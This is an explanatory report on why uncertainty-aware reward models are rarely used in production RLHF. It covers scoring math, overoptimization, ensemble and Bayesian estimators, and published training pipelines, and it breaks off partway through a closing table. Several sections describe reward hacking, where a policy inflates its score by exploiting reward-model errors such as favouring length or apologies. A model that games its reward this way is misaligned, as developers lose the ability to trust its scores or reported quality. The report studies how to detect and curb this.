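# Why uncertainty-aware reward models rarely reach production training

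## Reward models and what it means for one to be uncertain

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Developers use reward models to train chatbots because a computer can't use a formula to check much of what people want from an answer, such as tone, tact, and the right amount of detail. People compare answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm then pushes a language model toward answers with high predicted scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts this kind of preference tuning as one of three methods that turn a raw language model into an assistant, along with fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

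An ordinary reward model outputs only a score. Researchers have built many that also estimate how reliable that score is, but published accounts of how companies train the models they release mostly describe the ordinary kind.

### From a comparison to a score

A reward model is trained on human choices between two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Language models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Nobody graded either answer. The method is attractive because most people find it easier to pick the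 better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers y to another answer y′ is then

p(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The sigmoid of the difference, 1.5, is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82% of raters would choose Ramaphosa. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Here it is 0.20 if the rater picked Ramaphosa and 1.70 if the rater picked Zuma. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the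 probabilities or the penalties, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own.

Lambert describes the usual reward model as a pretrained language model with one small extra layer that converts the model's final internal state into a single number. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also covers generative judges, which write out an assessment before scoring, and methods that leave the reward implicit in the language model.

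### From a score to a trained policy

The language model in training is known as the policy. Its standard objective is expected reward minus β times KL:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the same model before preference tuning. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) restates the known result that the best policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

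If only the two South African answers are available and each starts at 50%, a β of 5 raises the probability of the Ramaphosa answer to 57%, a β of 1 raises it to 82%, and a β of 0.5 raises it to 95%. The same exponential applies to errors in the score, so at a β of 0.5, scoring an answer one point too high multiplies its odds by about seven.

Developers approach this optimum in several ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers from the policy, scores them and raises the probability of those that score higher than expected, while clipping each update so that the policy changes gradually. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces each according to how its reward compares with the group's average. GRPO provides little training signal when all the answers in a group are equally good or bad. In the training runs of *Calibrated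 Decision Rewards* (2026), 57% of the groups of eight answers were all right or all wrong. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's parameters. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so the developer doesn't need to train a separate reward model.

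When a reward model outputs only a score, every method that uses the score treats it as fact. A score of 2.0 has the same effect on the policy whether it rests on thousands of similar comparisons or the network extrapolated it without any relevant data.

### Why a tie is not ignorance

The Bradley-Terry formula produces a probability, but that probability alone doesn't show how uncertain the reward model is, because a value of 50% can arise in two quite different ways.

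A reward model might score two birthday poems, one rhymed and one not, at 1.0 each, which predicts that raters will prefer each poem 50% of the time. If thousands of raters have judged similar pairs and split evenly because some people like rhyme and others don't, that forecast is accurate, and another ten thousand labels wouldn't change it. Uncertainty that comes from noise or real disagreement among raters is called aleatoric, and it can be large. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) simulated raters who chose between answers with exactly the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives, and 33.6% of the 300,000 choices went to the answer with the lower true score.

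Now suppose a reward model scores two contracts written in Welsh, but its training comparisons included no contracts and no Welsh. The two scores might happen to be equal, which implies a 50% chance that the first contract is preferred. This 50% reflects a lack of evidence, and a few hundred labelled Welsh contracts could move it to 95% or 5%. Uncertainty that comes from too little data, and that more data would reduce, is called epistemic uncertainty.

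*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich framework for comparing reward models that report uncertainty, makes the distinction precise. Such a model gives each answer an interval of plausible scores instead of a single score. The highest plausible probability that one answer is preferred to another comes from comparing the top of the first answer's interval with the bottom of the second's, and the lowest comes from comparing the bottom of the first with the top of the second. The invented scores below show how much a single score leaves out.

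| Scores of the two answers | Margin on each score | Probability from scores alone | Range once the margins count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.0 | ±0.1 | 50% | 45% to 55% |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | ±2.0 | 50% | 2% to 98% |
| 2.0 and 0.5 | ±0.2 | 82% | 75% to 87% |
| 2.0 and 0.5 | ±1.5 | 82% | 18% to 99% |

The gap between two scores, whether wide or zero, therefore doesn't show how certain the reward model is about them. Some researchers use the gap as their uncertainty signal, but *RewardUQ* classes it as a measure of doubt about which answer a rater will pick, and not about the reward itself.

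The same framework splits the total variance of a rater's choice into an epistemic and an aleatoric part. Suppose several reward models fit the comparison data equally well. If they all predict a 50% chance that the rater prefers the first response, the variance is 0.25, and all of it is aleatoric. If half of them predict 5% and half predict 95%, the average and total variance stay the same, but 0.2025 of the variance now comes from differences between the models' predictions, which is the epistemic part. The most common way to estimate the epistemic part is to train several reward models and measure how much their predictions differ.

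The split, though, depends on the usual Bradley-Terry assumption that each answer has one true score and all the noise is in the rater's choice. Other researchers let the score itself vary, so that a reward model can have aleatoric uncertainty too. Liu and colleagues point out that raters differ in expertise, attention and values, which raises the question of whose score the model should estimate.

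Epistemic uncertainty is the part that matters most for training a policy. Hahami and colleagues argue that lowering the reward for answers the reward model is uncertain about helps only if the uncertainty estimate tracks epistemic uncertainty. A penalty on rater disagreement alone would steer the policy away from rhymed poems, even though the reward model has nothing left to learn about them.

### Overoptimization

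Epistemic uncertainty does harm mainly because training moves the policy's answers away from those in the comparison data. The harder a developer optimizes the policy, the more of its answers are unlike any that raters have judged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the resulting difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training answers and on the optimized policy's answers.

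*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of overoptimization. The team could not afford enough human labels to track true quality throughout training, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

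That pattern, a rising training score with falling true quality, is overoptimization. It is the measurable sign of reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting the reward's errors. For best-of-n sampling the gold score followed a simple curve,

R(d) = d · (a − b·d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the entire gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this form on data up to n = 1,000 and then checked that it held up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve with b·log d in place of b·d. Larger proxies had a smaller b, meaning that their scores stood up to more optimization.

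According to Gao and colleagues, quality falls rather than levelling off mainly because some answers lie outside the reward model's training data. Random error alone would not cause a fall. If a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, and both follow a bell curve, half of every apparent gain is real, so quality still rises. In their illustration, longer answers are always better within the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is better without limit, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after extra length stops helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies.

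The KL penalty is the standard defence, but it increases with distance from the reference model whether or not the reward model is reliable at that distance. In the 2022 experiments, it acted like early stopping, keeping the policy closer to its starting point without improving the gold score at any given distance. The team warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings. Their gold model was also a reward model, so the experiments left out the mistakes that human raters make.

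*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same kind of curve to DPO and related methods, so dropping the separate reward model does not remove overoptimization. In Aouad and colleagues' analysis, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely fitted the predicted dependence on M. Past a certain KL budget, only more comparisons increase the achievable gain, and they do so slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 40%.

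Overoptimization does not show up in every run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* trained a policy of 1.7 billion parameters against a judge built to be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often answers are correct. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy during the 100 training steps. This was a short run on questions with an answer key, a much easier setting than open-ended conversation.

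### What counts as uncertainty-aware, and as production

In this report, a reward model is uncertainty-aware if its developer estimates how far each score can be trusted and uses that estimate to change training or data collection. The developer might lower the reward for doubtful answers, as in Liu and colleagues' formula r − λs, where s is the uncertainty and λ sets the degree of caution. The developer might also remove doubtful examples from training or use the estimate to choose which pairs of answers go to human raters next. A KL penalty does not qualify because it contains no estimate of the reward model's reliability. Averaging the scores of several reward models and ignoring their disagreement does not qualify either, and neither does checking calibration once and then training on the scores alone.

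Production means the training procedure behind a model that a developer releases for general use. A method has reached production when public evidence shows that the developer used it to train such a model. An experiment in which a research team fine-tunes a released model does not count, and neither does a software library that offers the method. Companies omit many details from their technical reports, so a report that doesn't mention an uncertainty estimate is weaker evidence that none was used than a detailed description of the reward that rules one out.

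Researchers have measured overoptimization since 2022, and they trace much of it to answers on which the reward model has too little data. Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that comes from this lack of data. *RewardUQ*, a paper from ETH Zurich, cites more than a dozen earlier papers that estimate it and use it, yet describes most approaches as relying on single-point scores. The estimates may cost too much, work too poorly, or duplicate what simpler safeguards already do. Developers may also be passing up a real improvement.

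## How uncertainty is estimated and used in training

Most estimators of epistemic uncertainty rely on the fact that many different reward models can fit the same comparisons almost equally well. The scores from these models differ more on answers that don't resemble the training data, so the spread of the scores can indicate where data is missing. Some estimators get this spread by training several models, and others calculate it from a single model. Other methods train a model to predict how much human ratings will vary, which is a different quantity, though papers often call both "uncertainty".

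### Full ensembles

The most direct way to build an ensemble is to train several reward models separately. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built ensembles of five. All five models started from the same pretrained language model and were trained on the same comparisons with the same settings. They differed only in the random seed, which changed the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The variance of the five scores is the uncertainty estimate.

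In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. The models' scores for the same correct answer to the question of who created Superman varied widely.

However, raw scores can exaggerate disagreement between ensemble members. Only the difference between two scores has meaning, so a member that scores a pair of answers 1 and 0 agrees completely with one that scores them 11 and 10. Yet the standard deviation of their scores for the better answer is about 7. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the offset between members can change from prompt to prompt, which makes the lowest or median score across members meaningless. They add a small training penalty on the square of the pair's summed scores. This pushes the two scores to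 average zero, so both members in the example would move towards 0.5 and −0.5. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and calls it a crucial step that developers often overlook.

Changing the fine-tuning seed varies only the last stage of training, but Eisenstein's team at Google varied pretraining as well. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On data similar to their training data, the 25 models performed almost equally well. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining also tended to overrate the outputs that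 the others scored highest. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed therefore understates the uncertainty.

An ensemble captures epistemic uncertainty. When raters split evenly, as with the birthday poems, every member learns the tie, so the spread of their scores is small. The spread is also small when all the members make the same mistake, and the scores don't distinguish the two cases.

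### Shared backbones

Members of an ensemble can share most of their parameters. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared three designs. Write M for the parameters of the language model, L for those of the final scoring layer and A for those of a small adapter. An ensemble of k members then needs:

- k(M + L) parameters if every member is a full copy,
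- M + kL if the members share the language model and differ only in the scoring layer,
- M + kL + kA if each member also has its own adapter.

Five full copies of a 7-billion-parameter model have 35 billion parameters in total. One shared copy with five adapters of 10 million parameters each has about 7.05 billion, and one shared copy with only five separate scoring layers has barely more than the original 7 billion.

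In the scoring-layer design, often called a multi-head ensemble, the shared model converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, the embedding, and every head computes its score from it. The heads could easily converge on the same scores. To prevent this, *RewardUQ*, which uses small neural networks as heads on a frozen language model, adds a training penalty for moving each head's parameters away from their own random starting values. Where comparisons are plentiful, the data outweighs the penalty and the heads agree. Elsewhere, each head stays near its own starting point, so their scores differ. The estimate is still epistemic, but it excludes uncertainty about the embedding itself. If the language model maps a strange answer to nearly the same embedding as a familiar one, every head will score it as familiar.

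Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this problem by freezing the original weights and training small correction matrices alongside them, so each ensemble member can process the text slightly differently. Zhang's team found that adapters did poorly on a language model that had not been trained to predict rewards. So the team first trained the shared model and all the heads together on one set of comparisons, then trained separate adapters and heads on another.

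### Dropout and the Bayesian linear head

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's internal values, usually only during training. In Monte Carlo dropout, the developer leaves it on during scoring, runs the same answer through the network several times and takes the standard deviation of the scores. Each random subset gives a different plausible network, so this too approximates epistemic uncertainty. The standard deviation also depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses.

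The dropout version in *RewardUQ* uses the reward implicit in a policy trained with DPO. This reward is a constant times the logarithm of the factor by which training changed the answer's probability. The method applies dropout just before the layer that outputs word probabilities.

A Bayesian linear head replaces repeated scoring with a formula. The score is θ'z, where z is the embedding, written as a column of numbers, θ is a column of weights and the prime turns a column into a row. Before training, the developer assumes that the weights follow a bell curve around zero. After training, a standard approximation gives a new bell curve, centred on the best-fitting weights. A matrix H records how tightly the data constrains them:

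H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)' + λI,

where the sum runs over all comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the initial assumption. The uncertainty of a new answer is

u = √(z'H⁻¹z).

For example, an embedding might have only two numbers, one for politeness and one for whether the text is in Welsh. If λ is 1 and there are 99 comparisons, each between two non-Welsh answers that differ by one unit of politeness, H is a diagonal matrix with entries of 100 for politeness and 1 for Welsh. The uncertainty is then √(1/100), or 0.1, for one unit of politeness and 1 for one unit of Welsh. Adding 99 comparisons between Welsh and English answers would reduce the Welsh uncertainty to 0.1 as well. Comparisons between two Welsh answers would leave it at 1, because the Welsh parts cancel in z⁺ − z⁻.

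This form of H contains no labels, so disagreement among raters cannot raise the estimate, which makes it the most purely epistemic of the estimators. The full derivation weights each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the preferred answer wins. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in omitting these weights because they change with θ, and recomputing the whole sum each time would take a lot of compute.

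*RewardUQ* compared four of these estimators: small heads, LoRA adapters, dropout and the Bayesian head. Its ranking score rises when an estimator is confident in a correct prediction and falls when it is confident in a wrong one. An estimator counts as confident when the two answers' score intervals do not overlap. The Bayesian head came first in most settings but lost to the small heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons. The starting model mattered more than the estimator. The small heads and the Bayesian head, which keep the language model frozen, did well on top of Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on about 26 million comparisons, but did worse than adapters and dropout on a general-purpose language model. Most earlier papers had started from general-purpose models, so their results may understate how well the methods work. *RewardUQ*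 measured only the quality of the estimates and did not train any policies.

### Predicting the scatter of ratings

A mean-variance head gives each answer two outputs, a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Model*, trained one on HelpSteer 2, a dataset of answers rated for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. For each attribute the head describes a bell curve, and training makes the actual ratings as probable as possible. Apart from a constant, the penalty for a rating R is

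log σ + (R − μ)² / (2σ²).

If the ratings for some kind of answer typically differ from the mean by 2 points, this penalty is lowest when σ is 2. The head therefore learns how much ratings vary, which is aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty too, Lou's team trained three such models with different seeds and measured the largest gap between their scores.

The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. When the team tested the three models on arithmetic, as a stand-in for unfamiliar material, the gaps between the models grew, but so did the standard deviations that each one predicted. Nothing in training ensures that a network predicts scatter correctly on text unlike its training data, so the wide estimates there may be luck.

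Comparisons are more common than ratings, but whether they can train a model's σ depends on whether the penalty is computed before or after averaging over random scores. Lou and colleagues considered drawing a random score from each answer's bell curve and applying the usual Bradley-Terry penalty to the draws. They derived a gradient of zero for σ and concluded that comparisons cannot train it. The gradient is actually positive, because the penalty curve bends upward and random variation in the scores therefore raises the average penalty. Training would shrink every σ towards zero. Their practical conclusion still holds, because a σ that always shrinks carries no information.

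In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reversed the order by averaging the predicted probability over both bell curves before taking the logarithm. A larger σ then lowers the penalty when the model ranks a pair wrongly and raises it when the ranking is right, so σ grows where labels repeatedly contradict the scores. A single comparison still isn't enough to distinguish a wide spread from a narrow gap, because both can give the same prediction. For example, the first answer is predicted to win about 73% of the time if the means are 2 apart with a combined standard deviation of 2.8, or 1 apart with no spread.

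Sun's team measured uncertainty as the average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between an answer's bell curve and those of many other answers, rather than using σ directly. This measure responded to both kinds of uncertainty. It rose as the team reversed more of the training labels, peaked when about half were reversed, and fell as the reversed preference became consistent. It was also 48% to 110% higher on mathematics, legal questions and text in Chinese and Japanese than on familiar chat data.

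Other things being equal, the overlap measure penalizes a score less the further it stands out from the rest, which is awkward for an estimate meant to restrain reward hacking. Suppose every other answer has a mean of 0 and a σ of 1. A new answer with the same mean and σ overlaps completely and gets an uncertainty of 1. If the reward model wrongly gives the new answer a mean of 6 with the same σ, the uncertainty falls to 0.01. Even if σ rises to 3, the uncertainty is only about 0.3.

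A quantile head estimates the spread of ratings without assuming they follow a bell curve. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a method called UARM to train a reward model to output a series of cut-points, such as the values below which 5%, 10% and 15% of ratings should fall. Each cut-point is trained with the pinball loss, which weights guesses that are too low or too high according to the cut-point. For the 90% cut-point, the penalty is 0.9 for guessing one point too low and 0.1 for guessing one point too high, so the guess with the lowest penalty on average is the value that 90% of ratings fall below. The middle cut-point serves as the score.

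The cut-points may be overconfident, so UARM corrects them with conformal calibration, a method that checks intervals against held-out data. It works in three steps:

1. The developer sets aside 20% of the training data. With 20 bins between the cut-points, each bin should contain about 5% of ratings.
2. For each held-out answer, the developer counts how many neighbouring bins it takes, in the shortest possible block, to include the actual rating.
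3. The developer picks the smallest count that covers about 90% of the held-out answers. If the cut-points are accurate, that is 18 bins. If they are too close together, it might be 19. Every new answer then gets the shortest block of that many bins as its interval.

The interval describes the scatter of ratings, so it mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty. A new answer's rating falls inside its interval at least 90% of the time on average, provided new answers come from the same source as the held-out ones. Preference tuning violates this condition because it moves the policy towards answers unlike the held-out ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts, when severe, may make the intervals less reliable.

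### Lowering the reward for doubtful answers

Uncertainty estimates are most often used as a penalty during policy training. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine an ensemble's scores into one reward. The baseline takes the mean, which ignores disagreement between the scores. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the mean minus λ times the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median and the mean minus one standard deviation, and Zhang and colleagues tried the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

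The choice of rule can reverse which of two answers training favors. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a suspect answer a score of 3 and the other two give it −1, while all ten give a plain answer a score of 2.

| Rule | Suspect answer | Plain answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.2 | 2.0 | Suspect |
| Median | 3.0 | 2.0 | Suspect |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 1.92 | 2.0 | Plain |
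| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.78 | 2.0 | Plain |
| Mean − standard deviation | 0.51 | 2.0 | Plain |
| Lowest score | −1.0 | 2.0 | Plain |

The median favours the suspect answer even more strongly than the mean does, because it discards the two low scores. It protects against a minority of members that score too high, but not against a majority. Every penalty in the table helps only if the two models that gave low scores are right. If the answer deserves a 3, the penalty steers the policy away from a good answer.

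Hahami and colleagues derive the three main rules from one formula. They treat the reward for an answer as a probability distribution, which in the example puts 80% on a score of 3 and 20% on a score of −1. Then they imagine an adversary who may replace this distribution with a less favourable one but must pay β times the KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total of average score and payment that the adversary can reach. This minimum has an exact solution,

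r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the original distribution. The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each score r by exp(−r/β) and rescales, which shifts weight towards low scores.

At β = 1, the adversary raises the share of the two low scores from 20% to 93%, which lowers the average score from 2.2 to −0.73. Adding the adversary's penalty of 1.27 gives an effective reward of 0.54. The plain answer's effective reward is 2.0 at any β, because its ten scores are identical and reweighting them doesn't change the average. The plain answer therefore has the higher effective reward whenever β is below about 7.

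Expanding the formula shows where the familiar rules come from:

r̃ = mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

The third central moment measures how lopsided the distribution is. When β is very large, every term after the first vanishes and the rule becomes the mean. When β approaches zero, the adversary is barely penalized for changing the distribution, so all the weight goes to the lowest score and the rule becomes the worst case. If the distribution is normal, every term after the second is zero, which leaves the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β).

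The suspect answer's scores do not form a bell curve, so the variance rule only approximates the exact value, and it is less accurate at the lower β. At β = 1 the rule gives 0.78, reasonably close to the exact 0.54. At β = 0.25 it gives −3.5, while the exact value is −0.6 and no member of the ensemble scored the answer below −1. For this ensemble, the rule gives a value below the lowest score whenever β is under about 0.44.

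β is normally much smaller if it is also the weight of the policy's KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal "for simplicity", while noting that they play different roles and could differ. Coste and colleagues reported PPO runs with a KL weight of 0.01 and a λ of 0.1. Setting β equal to that KL weight would make λ 50, which is 500 times the value they used. In the example above, this would give the suspect answer a reward of about −140, whereas the exact formula at β = 0.01 would give −0.98, practically the worst case. The formula therefore shows how the rules are related, but developers still have to choose how cautious to be.

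The variance is also hard to estimate with only a few models. Hahami and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed scores, a variance estimated from five scores has a relative error of about 71%, and ten scores still give 47%. They nevertheless recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the higher-order terms are even harder to estimate from a few scores. The exact formula also has a weakness when β is small, because a single low score then determines the result.

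Subtracting for uncertainty makes sense when the main worry is reward hacking, but the opposite adjustment can also be justified. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with the signs reversed, β log E[exp(r/β)], by treating the reward as an unknown quantity and averaging over it in the standard Bayesian way, with no adversary. This version raises the reward for uncertain answers, so at β = 1 the suspect answer would get 2.78, more than its mean. A developer could use it deliberately to encourage the policy to explore answers whose reward is uncertain.

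Banerjee and colleagues put the uncertainty into the KL penalty and leave the reward unchanged. Their version of PPO multiplies each answer's KL term by the variance of its reward, so the penalty for raising an answer's probability is larger when the ensemble disagrees about it. Their example has three possible answers, the worst of which has by far the noisiest score. Over 1,000 random draws of the scores, a policy that ignored the variance did worse than choosing evenly among the three 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for a policy that included it. The noise in the simulation was well defined, whereas a real ensemble has to estimate it.

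### Reweighting answers within a group

In GRPO, an answer's advantage sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it. The advantage is the answer's score minus its group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. One inaccurate score can therefore distort the training signal for every answer in the group.

Pan and colleagues show this with four answers to a request for a brief and practical tip. The reward model gives 8.0 to a short, useful answer and a spurious 20.0 to a long, repetitive one full of bold type and buzzwords. The group mean is then 9.0, which gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15, so training makes it less likely, while the long answer gets +1.66. Without the long answer, the mean would be 5.3, and the useful answer would score well above it.

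UARM reduces the influence of scores with wide intervals. It first converts the width of each interval into a noise variance by dividing the width by 1.645 and squaring the result. This is a cautious conversion. A 90% interval on a bell curve is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, so the formula overstates the noise variance fourfold. It then subtracts the group's average noise variance from the variance of the scores. What is left, the signal variance, should reflect real differences in quality. The new advantage is

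[signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this answer)] × (score − group mean) / √(signal variance).

The fraction in square brackets is close to 1 when an answer's interval is narrow and close to 0 when the interval is very wide.

This correction reduces the bloated answer's advantage but leaves the useful answer's advantage negative. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the bloated answer and 1 for each of the others. The bloated answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.40, but the useful answer's also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.22. This is because the formula still uses the plain group mean of 9.0, which the spurious score has inflated, and now divides by a smaller number. If the standard deviation of the bloated answer's noise rises to 14, the average noise variance exceeds the variance of the scores, the signal variance drops to a tiny floor value,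 and the whole group stops contributing to training. Weighting the mean by reliability as well would lower it to about 6.1 when that standard deviation is 10, and the useful answer would get a positive advantage.

Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their experiments measure only how well the reward model predicts ratings. On the half of the test answers with the lowest uncertainty, UARM explained 54.3% of the variation in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings, against 52.7% for the best alternative. On UltraFeedback the figures were 79.4% and 77.0%. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of policy training to future work, so these results support the intervals but provide little evidence about the reweighting.

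### Filtering, choosing comparisons and routing

A developer can also drop answers with high uncertainty. Lou and colleagues set a threshold and removed any pair in which either answer's uncertainty exceeded it. On 2,000 held-out prompts, the reward model ranked the remaining pairs more accurately than the full set. Filtering only requires that the uncertainty estimates rank answers correctly from more to less certain, whereas a penalty also requires them to be on the right scale relative to the reward. But removing every unfamiliar answer also removes those the policy might have learned most from.

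The other two uses put extra effort into uncertain cases. In query selection, also called active learning, the developer sends human raters the pairs with the most uncertain reward scores. This requires an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, since choosing pairs by rater disagreement would keep adding labels that don't improve the reward model. In routing, the reward model scores the easy answers and a slower, stronger judge scores the uncertain ones, as in a 2026 method by Xu and colleagues that Hahami and colleagues cite.

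## What published pipelines report, and the view that the idea is already in use

Technical reports on released language models describe many kinds of reward, including reward model scores, grades from language models acting as judges, unit tests and answer keys. None of the reward stages described below estimates how reliable a learned score is. Google came closest with Gemma 3, which it trained using "weight averaged reward models", meaning several reward models merged into one (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Merging cancels some of the models' individual errors, as an ensemble does, but leaves no disagreement between them to measure.

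The gap between research and practice therefore depends partly on what counts as using the idea. A defender of the labs could argue that they already use weaker forms of it in production: merged reward models, votes among several judgements, and labels that record how sure a judge was.

### The reward stage since Llama 2

Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 is among the most detailed public accounts of RLHF on a released model. Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It used the safety score for prompts it had tagged as risky and for answers whose safety score was very low, and the helpfulness score for everything else. The two models are not an ensemble because they score different qualities, so the gap between their scores does not measure uncertainty. For example, clear instructions for picking a lock might correctly score high on helpfulness and low on safety.

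Llama 2 did make use of the raters' own doubt. Raters marked the preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, with "unsure" sharing the last category. Meta turned this rating into a margin m and changed the penalty for each comparison to

−log sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′) − m).

In one of the settings Meta tested, the margin m was 1 for "significantly better" and 0 for the lowest category. If a reward model scores the preferred answer 2.0 and the other 0.5, the penalty is 0.20 without a margin and 0.47 with a margin of 1. Training therefore pushes scores further apart where raters saw a clear difference. The finished reward model still returns a single number for each answer.

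Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 in 2024, saying that the improvements from it diminished as the data grew. It kept a simpler use of the same ratings by training only on comparisons marked "significantly better" or "better" and discarding pairs of similar answers. The reward model then picked the best of several sampled answers for fine-tuning, and Meta used DPO for preference tuning. Both the margin and the filter rely on raters' reports about answers they had seen, so neither helps with answers unlike any in the data, where overoptimization causes problems.

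Several reports from 2025 still describe an ordinary learned score for open-ended questions. Alibaba's Qwen3 used rule-based checks, a language model that compared answers with references, and, where no reference existed, a reward model trained on human preferences. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 combined a reward model trained on human preferences with AI feedback and rules. Other developers had moved to generative judges. Nvidia trained one to compare pairs of answers for Nemotron 3 Nano, and the Allen Institute for AI used a language model to grade open-ended answers for OLMo 3. Mistral's Magistral, a reasoning model trained on mathematics and code, used only rule-based checks, as did JetBrains's coding model Mellum 2. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says this was partly to keep a reward model's noise out of training.

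DeepSeek has gone furthest in dropping the scalar reward model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, a 2026 paper that reconstructs how AI research projects developed, quotes DeepSeek as saying that it used no neural reward model in its experimental R1-Zero because of the risk of reward hacking in large-scale training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also drops the scalar reward model for tasks that have no simple check. DeepSeek wrote rubrics for these tasks and had the policy grade answers against them. Reinforcement learning improved the policy's grading along with its answering, and DeepSeek reports "highly robust scoring" from only a small set of human annotations. Its description of the grading mentions no vote, variance or confidence estimate.

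Using one network as both writer and judge removes the need for a separate reward model, but it also makes the judge prone to the writer's errors. Suppose the policy has wrongly learned that Jacob Zuma is still South Africa's president. It may write that and then mark it correct, unless the rubric supplies the right name. An ensemble helps only where its members make different mistakes, and here both roles use the same network.

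The reward also has a smaller role in V4's final stage. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models, then replaced the last mixed round of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to them. An uncertainty estimate could improve the specialists, but the final stage has no reward to adjust. DeepSeek's model card for V4.1 Flash also lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation in that order.

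Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, has also had a model grade its own outputs against rubrics, and it combined these grades with verifiable rewards.

The table lists the nearest thing to an uncertainty estimate in each account. None of the entries measures how reliable a score is.

| Model | Reward for open-ended answers | Reward models or judges | Nearest thing to an uncertainty estimate | What it changes |
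|---|---|---|---|---|
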